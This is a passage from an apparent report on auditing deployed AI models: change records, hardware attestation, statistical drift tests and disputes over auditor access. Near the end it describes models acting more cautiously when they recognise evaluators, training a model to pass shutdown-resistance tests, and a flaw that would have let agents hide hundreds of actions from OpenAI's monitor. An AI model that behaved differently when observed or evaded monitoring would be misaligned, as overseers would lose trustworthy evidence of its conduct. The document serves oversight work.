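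In the tests, the new cut-off lets through 70 of the 500 hazardous requests, up from 15 at the old one. It also mistakenly blocks 50 of the 5,000 ordinary research requests, down from 400. The head of safety, who doesn't report to the product team, decides that this is acceptable for verified customers if staff review a sample of what the relaxed filter lets through.

After the release, a program compares the settings on every live server with the approved version. It also has to check that every approved change reached the servers, because an approved safety fix may have missed some of them. In this case everything matches.

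The auditor then counts the accounts that get the 0.80 cut-off and finds 1,950. The approved rule covers any account with a "verified research" label, and sales staff have given that label to 750 customers whom nobody verified. The rule hasn't changed, so its hash still matches.

To see whether this did any harm, the auditor searches the request log and finds that the 750 accounts sent 40 requests scoring from 0.50 up to 0.80. Specialists can read those requests if the developer has kept the text. To check that the filter works as recorded, the auditor also sends a harmless message that scores 0.65 from a verified account and from an ordinary one. The filter should block only the message from the ordinary account.

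The developer can remove the 750 labels. But the audit's conclusion depended on the filter blocking at least 95 per cent of the hazardous test requests for every customer. The filter now blocks only 86 per cent for the 1,200 verified accounts, so the conclusion no longer holds for them, even though the head of safety properly approved the change.

### Remote attestation

In this example, the auditor relies on the developer's own program to report which settings are in use. An engineer who can change the filter might also be able to make that program return the old hash. Remote attestation, a signed statement from secure hardware about which software and model it is running, would make this much harder. It works roughly as follows:

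1. The auditor reviews the source code of the serving software, builds a copy and notes its hash.
2. The developer starts the software in an enclave, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's administrators can't read or alter. The processor hashes the software as it starts.
3. The software loads the weights, prompts and filter settings, and adds their hashes to the record.
4. The auditor sends a fresh random number.
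5. The processor signs the hashes and the random number with a secret key built into the hardware. If a graphics processor (GPU) runs the model, it provides a signed report of its own.
6. The auditor checks the signatures against the manufacturers' keys, the hashes against the baseline, and the random number against the one sent.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the random number stops the operator from replaying an old report. If all the checks pass, the auditor has strong evidence that a particular machine loaded the expected software and model.

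The basic measurement in that evidence covers only what the machine loaded at launch, so a later change to a setting appears only if the software measures it again. Besides the attested machine, the developer may also run others that the auditor doesn't know about. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to close part of this gap. It signs every answer together with hashes of the prompt and the model and the result of the model's audit, so a user can check that the answer came from the audited model.

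The auditor also has to trust the hardware. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) excludes physical attacks from its security claims, such as tapping the connections to a computer's memory or swapping its GPUs. This exclusion matters when the company under audit owns the building and so has physical access to the machines. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that attestation moves trust to the chip vendor's keys and firmware, and that it doesn't extend to Google's TPU chips or Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic runs Claude on both, as well as on Nvidia GPUs. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, two cloud services that offer Claude, don't provide attested answers through their interfaces.

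Attestation might not have exposed Anthropic's 2025 faults even if it had covered every chip. The compiler bug appeared after an intentional code change, so the hashes would have matched the approved version. The misrouted requests went to genuine Anthropic servers, each of which could have passed its own check. To find the misrouting, someone would have had to compare the configuration each request needed with that of the server it reached.

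### What the trials found

Schnabl and colleagues let an auditor and a developer test a model without revealing confidential material to each other. The auditor loads encrypted questions into an enclave, and the developer loads encrypted weights. The enclave runs the test and releases only the score and a signature linking it to the hashes of the model and the questions.

Their prototype ran Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, on an ordinary processor, with each weight compressed to 4 bits so that the model fit into memory. It answered 51.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for a 16-bit version on a GPU. The design lets a developer audit a compressed model and serve the full one, with proof that the compressed model came from the full one. The difference in scores is still a reason to test the version that customers use.

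The prototype was also slow, at 1.84 tokens a second compared with 202 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put its cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but the prices they list, $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, imply about 48 times. The 21.7 figure matches running on an ordinary processor without the enclave.

Newer chips have greatly reduced the method's computing overhead. Chantasantitam and colleagues used Nvidia's H100 GPUs, while *EnclaveX* (2026) reports a test on the later H200. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) report tests on a newer generation.

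| Trial | Model and hardware | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | 8 billion weights, ordinary processor | 2.2 times the cost without an enclave |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Language models, H100 | Less than 11% for common operations |
| *EnclaveX* | 8 billion weights, H200 | None from attestation, beyond that of the protected machine |
| Yin and Wang | Several models, B300 | 13–27% less output |
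| Asad and Grunseid | 229 billion weights, four or eight B200s | About 1.5–3%, well configured |

These figures measure different things. Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead of running inside the protected environment but not that of attestation itself. Badly configured software raised their overhead to 30 to 40 per cent, which may help explain why Yin and Wang found a larger loss. Yin and Wang recovered 57 per cent of the loss in one test by changing one software setting, though many of their results come from single runs. All four work for companies in the confidential-computing business, so an independent trial would be welcome.

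Cost no longer looks like the main obstacle, at least on Nvidia hardware, but incomplete attestation coverage is still a problem for models that need many chips. Yin and Wang found that a customer renting part of a B300 system could not get attestation for the software that controls the network between GPUs or for its routing tables.

### Deciding which changes are material

A change is material if nobody should rely on the earlier conclusion without a review. The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is material. Months of extra training on French poetry might leave every safety result unchanged, while raising one cut-off from 0.50 to 0.80 let nearly five times as many hazardous requests through.

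Starting from the audit's conditions makes more sense. The auditor and the developer could agree that a change needs review if it alters something a condition depends on, or if it moves an agreed test result beyond a set limit. They would need statistics to tell a real change in the result from chance. The rule should also cover events outside the company. If a researcher publishes a reliable way around the biology filter, the condition that depends on it may fail even though the developer has changed nothing.

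The developer should compare each version with the audited baseline as well as with the previous version. Suppose the filter blocks 97 per cent of hazardous requests at the audit, and the developer reviews any update that lowers this rate by more than 2 points from the previous version. Five updates that each lowered it by 1.5 points would all escape review and leave the rate at 89.5 per cent. Comparison with the baseline would trigger a review at the second update, when the rate fell to 94 per cent, below the 95 that the audit's conclusion requires.

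If a rule is so sensitive that every edit to a prompt triggers a review, the auditor will spend the year on trivial changes and may start approving them unread. Brundage and colleagues caution auditors against over-reacting and acknowledge that the field has no consensus on what should trigger a new certification.

### Who sets the trigger

Existing rules deal with changes between reviews in several ways.

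| Approach | Status | What happens when something changes |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Statute | The developer reports on models it considers "substantially modified" |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code under a statute | The developer assesses risk again before a significant update |
| Change control plans for medical devices | Statute, with regulator's guidance | Changes within an approved plan can go ahead; others may need a new application |
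| Surveillance audits | Established standard | The certifier returns at least once a year |
| SOC 2 gap letters | Business custom | The company states whether its controls have changed since the last report |
| Certificates that lapse | Published proposal | The certificate loses its force until someone reviews the change |

The Illinois General Assembly gave developers the most discretion. They set their own test for when a modified model needs a new transparency report, and any criteria for updating their framework. A developer could choose a test based only on additional training, so relaxing a filter would never require a new report. The Act also requires a report only when the developer deploys the modified model, which it defines as making the model available to a third party, so a version used only by the company's own engineers needs none. A developer that materially changes its framework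 must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, so an auditor can at least see when the criteria changed.

In Europe, the Code's risk-management process applies before a developer releases a new model with systemic risk and before a significant update, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu notes that developers must state in their frameworks what triggers an evaluation. The Code requires more planning than Illinois does, although the developer still writes the framework.

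The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make, how they will test them and what risks the changes might create. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each one. An AI developer's plan might allow the cut-off for verified accounts to rise to 0.60 if the filter still blocked 95 per cent of the test set. The move to 0.80 would need a separate review. Illinois has no regulator to approve such plans, and an auditor who approved one would later have to audit the results of their own decision.

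Under ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, certificates normally run for three years, with a lighter surveillance audit at least once each calendar year between full reviews. Annual audits would still be too infrequent to catch a change like the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released and withdrew within a week.

SOC 2 gap letters (also called bridge letters) offer less protection. They cover the time between the end of one report's period and the next report, usually no more than about three months. Each letter is the company's own statement (a management representation), which the accountants don't test. In the filter example, an honest manager who knew only about the 1,200 approved accounts could sign one without mentioning the other 750.

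Brundage and colleagues propose that a certificate remain valid only while its stated assumptions hold. After a material change, it would be flagged or downgraded until the auditor had reviewed the change. Certificates could also expire after a fixed time. They compare this with aviation, where an organization whose activities no longer meet the requirements must apply to amend its certificate.

This would fit frontier AI better than a report that stays unchanged for a year, but it could discourage urgent fixes. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt late on a Sunday, and waiting for an auditor would have prolonged the problem. A workable rule would let a developer release an urgent fix immediately, as long as the auditor received the change record and test results within a few days.

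## Testing whether behaviour has changed

A complete change record shows an auditor what the developer altered, but not how much the model's behaviour changed or whether it changed for an unrecorded reason. The auditor has to question the model again and compare its answers with those from the baseline. No statute or auditing standard prescribes how to do this for frontier models. The statistical methods are mostly old and well understood, but researchers began applying them to commercial language models only in the last few years.

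### Why the same files can give different answers

An auditor can't just ask a question twice and check that the answers match, because a language model usually picks each token at random. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z<sub>i</sub> / T) ÷ Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub> / T)

Here z<sub>i</sub> is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks a lower-scoring token. Suppose a hazardous request leaves only two likely opening tokens, one that starts a refusal (score 5) and one that starts a helpful answer (score 3). The model refuses 98.2 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and 88.1 per cent at a temperature of 1. The weights are identical in both cases, so the auditor would want to detect changes in temperature as well.

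At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token. This removes the deliberate randomness, but some variation remains because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. If a computer keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when it adds from the left, and to 101 when it adds the two small numbers first. Servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can affect the result. Successive requests may also go to different chips. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and found that the probabilities it returned kept fluctuating around their averages. Such fluctuations rarely matter, but when two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can change which one is picked and so change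 the rest of the answer.

The auditor therefore has to collect many answers on each occasion and compare the two distributions, just as checking whether a coin has become more biased takes many tosses each time.

### A test agreed in advance

A sound procedure might run as follows:

1. At the audit, the auditor writes prompts that bear on the audit's conditions and keeps them private.
2. The auditor runs each prompt several times on the baseline and records the temperature and other settings.
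3. Before anyone sees later results, the auditor and the developer agree on a tolerance, such as two percentage points, and on the method of analysis.
4. Months later, the auditor runs the same prompts with the same settings, through the same route that customers use.
5. The auditor applies a two-sample test, which estimates how easily chance could have produced the difference between the two sets of answers.
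6. If there were several comparisons, the auditor corrects for their number.

The third step matters because a developer that sees the results first can nearly always find a reason why a two-point fall is acceptable.

One simple two-sample test shuffles the results. Suppose the system correctly refused 98 of 100 hazardous requests at the audit and 94 of 100 later. A computer randomly splits the 200 results into two groups of 100, and repeats this thousands of times. The groups differ by four or more correct refusals in about 28 per cent of the shuffles, so chance could easily explain the difference. Auditors conventionally call a result significant if chance would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time.

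The auditor should also compare the baseline with itself, since a test that keeps reporting changes when nothing has changed is faulty. If an AI model decides which answers count as refusals, the auditor should use the same checkpoint of that model for both sets of answers. Otherwise a change in the grader could look like a change in the system.

The correction in the last step limits false alarms. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, because 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.64. The Bonferroni correction is the simplest remedy. It divides the level by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 is tested at the 0.25 per cent level. An automatic test that ran every hour at the 5 per cent level would raise about 438 false alarms a year, and staff would soon stop reading them.

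### How many trials the auditor needs

Suppose the auditor wants to detect a fall in correct refusals from 98 to 96 per cent. The number of trials depends on the significance level and on the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real change of that size. With p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> as the two refusal rates, the usual formula for a 5 per cent level and 80 per cent power is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] ÷ (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

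n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

The auditor needs about 1,140 independent trials before the change and the same number after it. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 comparisons, each number rises to about 2,170.

Repeated answers to the same prompt may not be independent. Suppose an auditor collects 1,140 answers by asking 114 prompts ten times each. If the model always refuses some of those prompts and always answers the others, the auditor learns no more about hazardous requests in general than from asking each prompt once. Repeats are useful for measuring how the model treats a particular prompt. To draw conclusions about a whole class of requests, the auditor needs many different prompts.

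A fall from 98 to 96 per cent means that failures double, from 2 to 4 per cent. A doubling is much harder to detect when failures are rarer:

| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Trials needed each time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 11,700 |
| 0.02% | 0.04% | 118,000 |
| 0.002% | 0.004% | 1.18 million |

The auditor needs about ten times as many trials to test for a failure that is ten times rarer. The failures that worry legislators most, such as a model giving real help with a weapon, may be too rare for this kind of test to be practical. The auditor should instead search for those with the hardest prompts specialists can devise.

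### Showing that nothing important has changed

Developers often report that a test found "no significant difference", but a small test will usually find none even when behaviour has changed. A company that wanted a reassuring result could therefore get one by running few trials. By the same formula, 100 trials before and 100 after would detect the fall from 98 to 96 per cent only about 13 per cent of the time.

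An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor starts by assuming that the refusal rate has moved by at least the agreed tolerance, δ, and the data have to rule this out:

Starting assumption: |p<sub>after</sub> − p<sub>before</sub>| ≥ δ

Conclusion, if the data rule it out: |p<sub>after</sub> − p<sub>before</sub>| < δ

The auditor calculates a 90 per cent confidence interval for the change. If the whole interval lies between −δ and +δ, the auditor can conclude, at the 5 per cent level, that any change is smaller than the tolerance. The interval is 90 rather than 95 per cent because the method combines two one-sided tests, each at 5 per cent. Drug regulators use the same idea to decide whether a generic medicine matches the original.

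These invented results show how the two tests can disagree, with a tolerance of two points:

| Correct refusals before | Correct refusals after | 90% interval for the fall, in points | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 of 100 | 98 of 100 | −3.3 to 3.3 | No significant difference | Equivalence not shown |
| 1,117 of 1,140 | 1,112 of 1,140 | −0.6 to 1.5 | No significant difference | Equivalent |
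| 1,117 of 1,140 | 1,094 of 1,140 | 0.8 to 3.2 | Significant fall | Equivalence not shown |
| 98,000 of 100,000 | 97,500 of 100,000 | 0.4 to 0.6 | Significant fall | Equivalent |

With only 100 trials, even two identical scores can't show equivalence. With 100,000, the auditor can be sure that refusals fell and equally sure that they fell by less than the tolerance. (The intervals use a standard approximation, and when failures are very few an exact method is safer.)

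If the true rate is 98 per cent both times, an auditor needs about 840 trials on each occasion for an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence within two percentage points, and about 3,360 to show it within one point. If only a fall matters, a one-sided test with the two-point tolerance needs about 610.

The choice of tolerance is a judgment about safety and can't be determined statistically. A seemingly strict tolerance of two percentage points allows the failure rate almost to double when the baseline fails 2 per cent of the time.

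### Model Equality Testing

Refusal rates measure only one aspect of a model's behaviour. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask the broader question of whether two services produce the same distribution of text. They wanted to know whether companies that serve other developers' open-weight models were running the published weights or a compressed or altered version.

In their main experiments, the tester picks 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asks each service to continue them for up to 50 tokens. For any two continuations of the same passage, a function called a kernel measures how alike they are. Gao and colleagues got the best results from a very simple one, which counts the positions where both texts have the same token. The test then combines three averages:

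MMD = (average similarity within sample P) + (average similarity within sample Q) − 2 × (average similarity between P and Q)

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose that, for each service, two continuations match in 12 positions on average. If continuations from different services also match in 12, the result, ignoring scaling, is 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0, which indicates no difference. If they match in only 9, the result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To check whether that is more than chance, the tester shuffles the continuations between services or draws repeated samples from the reference model.

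With an average of ten samples per prompt, this test had a median power of 77.4 per cent across several kinds of compression and a hidden watermark. It was much weaker at telling 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones. It detected small amounts of further training more than half the time, even after a single pass through 1,000 examples. The test detected training on computer code from the Wikipedia continuations, which suggests that auditors can use a general test to pick up retraining on a subject it doesn't cover.

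In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a program can send requests to a model) that nine companies were using to serve four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some by as much as a different model would have. To be fair to the companies, the researchers flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions. Each test cost less than $1. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine companies, and its endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this, and the researchers shared nothing with the companies before publishing.

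A flagged endpoint is different but not necessarily worse. On a set of programming problems, the size of the discrepancy explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in how much the services' accuracy differed. The method also needs a reference, which for a closed model could be answers collected at the time of the audit or, better, the stored baseline.

### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

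Later methods need fewer queries or detect smaller changes, but several of them need more access.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) addresses the risk that a provider recognizes test prompts and sends them to the genuine model, or substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests. The tester therefore uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic and sends each one to the service only once. The tester also draws many answers to each prompt from a trusted copy of the model, then ranks the service's answer among them by how predictable its words are to that copy. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. Over many prompts, the ranks should then spread evenly, and if they bunch together, the models differ.

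This test had more statistical power than Model Equality Testing on the substitutions Zhu and colleagues tried, including compressed models and hidden instructions that weakened a model's safeguards. Because the tester needs a working copy of the model, outsiders can use the test only on open-weight models. An Illinois auditor might be able to use it on a closed model if the developer kept the baseline version running.

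The log-probability method from Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues deals directly with hardware noise. The tester sends the prompt "x" and requests a single token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some services provide. The tester averages those probabilities over about ten requests, then uses a shuffling (permutation) test to judge whether the averages have changed by more than they usually fluctuate.

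Chauvin and colleagues tried this on 290 slightly altered versions of five small open-weight models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing and 0.878 for comparing scores on 100 algebra questions. The team designed the benchmark and filled it with very small changes, which suits a sensitive method. The cost difference is harder to dispute. Sampling every hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 with their method, $146 with Model Equality Testing and $332 with the algebra questions.

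The team also monitored 189 live endpoints for more than four months. At one provider, Fireworks, it found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints, or about 2.2 per endpoint a year. But only 23 per cent of the endpoints it could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities the method needs.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement by choosing prompts on which two tokens almost tie for the highest score. They call these prompts border inputs. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, so each appears half the time. If someone retrains the model slightly and one score rises by 0.01, that token will appear more than 99.99 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.001. On an ordinary prompt, where the leading token is far ahead, the same change would have no visible effect.

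To find border inputs, the tester sends random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. For most of the live services tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The tests covered 131 endpoints from 34 providers, and the method cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that also relied only on the model's output.

| Method | What the tester needs | Reported cost |
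|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Answers from the service and from a reference | Under $1 per test |
| Rank-based test | One answer per prompt, and a running copy of the reference model | One request per prompt, plus the copy's computing |
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of the likeliest tokens | $0.14 a year for hourly sampling |
| Border inputs | Single tokens at the lowest temperature | About 1/30 of earlier output-only methods |

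A test this sensitive works best as an alarm. It may go off only because the developer installed new chips, and the reply to "x" can't show whether the model has become more willing to help with a weapon. When it goes off, the auditor can check the change record and rerun the larger test of refusals.

Inexpensive monitoring can miss a fault that affects few requests. When Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8 per cent of requests, one test request an hour would have reached the wrong server about once every five days, and a single odd answer would probably have looked like noise.

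### The dispute over GPT-4's prime numbers

The best-known claim of drift comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. One task was to say whether a number was prime. In the first version of the study, GPT-4 correctly classified 97.6 per cent of 500 numbers in March and 2.4 per cent in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many people wrongly took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse.

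All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 per cent and one that always answered "composite" (not prime) would have scored zero. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested the same versions on 500 composite numbers. The March version nearly always guessed "prime", and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In most cases neither did the arithmetic. The March version would list every divisor it needed to check, then give an answer without checking them.

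Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers. On the mixed set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, and the June version labelled almost every number composite. (The paper gives this share as 99.7 per cent, but the two figures it adds together total 98.7.) This complicates the criticism a little, because the March version was not answering "prime" every time. To score 84 per cent, it must have identified at least 68 per cent of the composite numbers. The results probably differ because Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with a factor below 30, to prevent shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Most composite numbers of that size have such a factor, so the March version could have identified many of them in the mixed set.

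The June version had also stopped following Chen and colleagues' instruction to think step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. The instruction had raised accuracy from 59.6 to 84.0 per cent in March, but it made almost no difference in June because the model gave no steps.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, what a model can do, from behavior, what it does in response to a particular prompt. They found a change in behavior but no evidence of lost capability, since a different prompt might still have produced the steps. The study's programming results had a similar problem. The June version added explanatory text around its code, and the researchers counted the answer as a failure because it wouldn't run as written, whether or not the code itself was correct.

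An audit of refusals can usually focus on the model's behaviour, since that is what users encounter, but an audit of dangerous abilities needs to establish what the model is capable of. If a model's score on a virology test falls from 60 to 40 per cent, it may have lost the knowledge or only become reluctant to answer in the required format. The auditor can't tell which from the original prompts, and should let specialists try to elicit the knowledge by other means before reporting that the model has become safer. A larger sample wouldn't have helped in the GPT-4 case either, because the fall on the 500 primes would already have passed any test of significance.

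### Prompts that leak and models that notice

A private prompt is no longer fully private once the auditor sends it to the developer's servers. The developer may log it and later train on it, or an engineer may quietly fix the exact failures it exposes. Auditors can keep some prompts in reserve and use each only once. If scores hold steady on the old prompts but fall on comparable new ones, the old set has probably leaked.

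A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes August 2026 research in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but changed the apparent identity of the person asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the person seemed to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognized the person. Newer models no longer do, which makes the effect harder to detect.

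When an auditor compares two versions of a model, this bias cancels out only if both versions recognize the test equally often. Suppose both refuse 99.5 per cent of the hazardous requests they recognize as tests. The baseline recognizes a fifth of the auditor's prompts and refuses 95 per cent of the rest, so it scores 95.9 per cent. A later version recognizes four-fifths of the prompts and refuses 93 per cent of the rest, so it scores 98.2 per cent. The score rises even though the later version refuses a smaller share of hazardous requests from real users.

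This may well become more common. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay OpenAI's chief scientist published in November 2026, warns that models will grow more aware of when someone is evaluating them and that current methods of auditing their alignment will get worse, as reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The essay also includes data on how well the company's successive base models predict held-out text, but these figures track progress in pre-training and can't show whether a deployed model has drifted.

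The last gap is that a test covers only the prompts in it. An auditor who writes in English from an ordinary account won't see a change that affects only Hindi, or only accounts with a relaxed filter. General prompts also won't reveal a backdoor triggered by a particular phrase. Broad retraining tends to leave traces throughout a model's behaviour, as the Wikipedia experiment showed, but a developer can change a filter or a routing rule so narrowly that all other behaviour stays the same.

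### What live monitoring adds

Monitoring a model in use covers some of what fixed prompts miss, because real users send requests that auditors would not think of, in many languages and from many kinds of account. The model is also less likely to classify these requests as tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining periodic deep reviews of a company's slower-moving practices with continuous automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as the behaviour of its API.

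Live traffic also provides larger samples than a test can. If a service received 10 million requests a day and one in a thousand was hazardous, it would take about four months to collect the 1.18 million hazardous requests needed to detect a doubling in the failure rate from 0.002 to 0.004 per cent. Somebody would still have to identify the failures, and the developer may have promised customers not to keep the text.

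The main difficulty is that users change too. If a model refused 3 per cent of biology questions in January and 2 per cent in June, it may have become more permissive, or more students may have been asking harmless homework questions. If the developer has kept January's requests, the auditor can separate these explanations by running them on the June system. The program that counts refusals can also drift, so the auditor should occasionally rerun it on a fixed set of conversations labelled by people.

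Experts disagree about how much to expect from such monitoring. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model when it doesn't detect that they are observing it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of live use don't let anyone anticipate problems. Both are right, so the fixed prompts are worth keeping. An auditor can use them to test a new version before release, when there is no live use to monitor.

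A voluntary pilot at OpenAI will combine the two kinds of evidence. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's description of agreements it signed with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will use its own tests, monitoring systems and the behavior those systems flagged to examine whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use. METR will sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date to look for misbehavior that the company's tests and monitors may have missed.

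## When the developer limits what auditors see

An auditor can search a log, rerun a test or compare hashes only if the developer provides access. The Illinois Act gives auditors a right to what they reasonably need but has no procedure for settling disputes over what that includes. Outside assessors had such disputes with OpenAI in 2026, during voluntary assessments much narrower than an Illinois audit will be.

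### The developers' reasons

The most obvious reason for a developer to limit access is to protect trade secrets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the word probabilities a model returns, which are useful for detecting drift, can also reveal its size and architecture. An assessor who works for several developers could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that AI companies worry about visiting staff taking secrets to rivals.

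Giving auditors access also creates security risks. An auditor who finds a way around a safety filter has information an attacker would want, and the auditor's computers may be easier to break into than the developer's. Evaluators often test dangerous abilities on a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. A dishonest evaluator could use that model to plan a cyberattack.

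Developers have also promised many customers that nobody will read their conversations. Giving auditors access takes staff time, because someone has to set up accounts, escort visitors and answer questions, and the people who can do this well are usually busy. A long assessment may delay a release. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, wants the depth and timing of outside assessments to depend on the model, how the developer will deploy it and the assessors' qualifications.

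Charnock and colleagues also list reputational damage among the risks of deeper access. This should make auditors suspicious, because a developer that wants to hide an embarrassing record can say that releasing it would endanger security, and an outsider who hasn't seen the record can't easily disagree.

### What a gap can hide

Suppose a developer has records of 2,000 sessions in which staff opened the weights, and withholds 5 per cent of them. The auditor checks 59 of the others at random and finds nothing wrong. If the developer chose which records to withhold, every failure could be among them, so the worst-case failure rate is

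w + (1 − w)p

where w is the share withheld and p is the upper bound for the rest. With w = 0.05 and p = 0.0495, this comes to 9.7 per cent. If the auditor checks all 1,900 available sessions, p falls to zero, but the worst case is still 5 per cent. Testing more of the records the developer has released can't make up for the ones it hasn't.

Auditors sometimes lack a whole type of record. A developer could train a model specifically to do well on tests of whether it resists being shut down, and the model's answers may look the same with or without that training. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley, chief of staff at the AI safety group Palisade Research, who argued that outsiders can detect such training only if they have employee-level access, including to training data and evaluation logs.

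Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final checkpoint shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. They also don't examine the company's own procedures, including whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) adds that tests based only on a model's answers become less reliable as models learn to recognize tests. Apollo Research wants outsiders to assess whole training runs, including intermediate checkpoints, reward signals, fine-tuning data and the developer's response to warning signs. It has an interest in this argument because it plans to offer such assessments, but the Hugging Face case supports the argument.

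### Grades of access

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They define three Access Levels, distinct from the AI Assurance Levels for whole audits. The column on training data shows how much the level would matter to an auditor checking a biology filter.

| Level | Access to the model | Information on training data | When it might be enough |
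|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read answers (black-box) | Topics and websites the developer excluded | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| AL2 | See word probabilities and some internal activity; fine-tune on the evaluator's own data (gray-box) | Estimates of how much hazardous material got past the filters | A large jump in abilities |
| AL3 | See and change internal activity; test the safety filters directly (white-box) | Detailed make-up of the data, and controlled searches of it | A step-change in abilities, or a release that depends on the result |

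At AL2, the auditor would receive the developer's own estimate of what the filter missed. The auditor could search the data to check that estimate only at AL3. The lowest level of disclosure for the developer's internal test results may be only a yes-or-no answer. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results, and such an assurance is a management representation.

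The time evaluators get varies as much as their access. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the developer may keep changing the model during a longer evaluation, so evaluators could end up studying a version the developer never releases.

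The taxonomy is for evaluating dangerous abilities and barely covers the records that make up most of a company audit, such as approvals, access logs and minutes. Auditors and developers have to choose among more ordinary arrangements for those records.

### Four ways to protect secrets

The simplest arrangement is for auditors to read sensitive material on the developer's premises. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. CNA reports that both had an escort and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, one of which agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. So auditors can do useful work under close supervision. But they depend on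 the developer to supply the right documents, and without copies they can't recheck a passage that later turns out to matter. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

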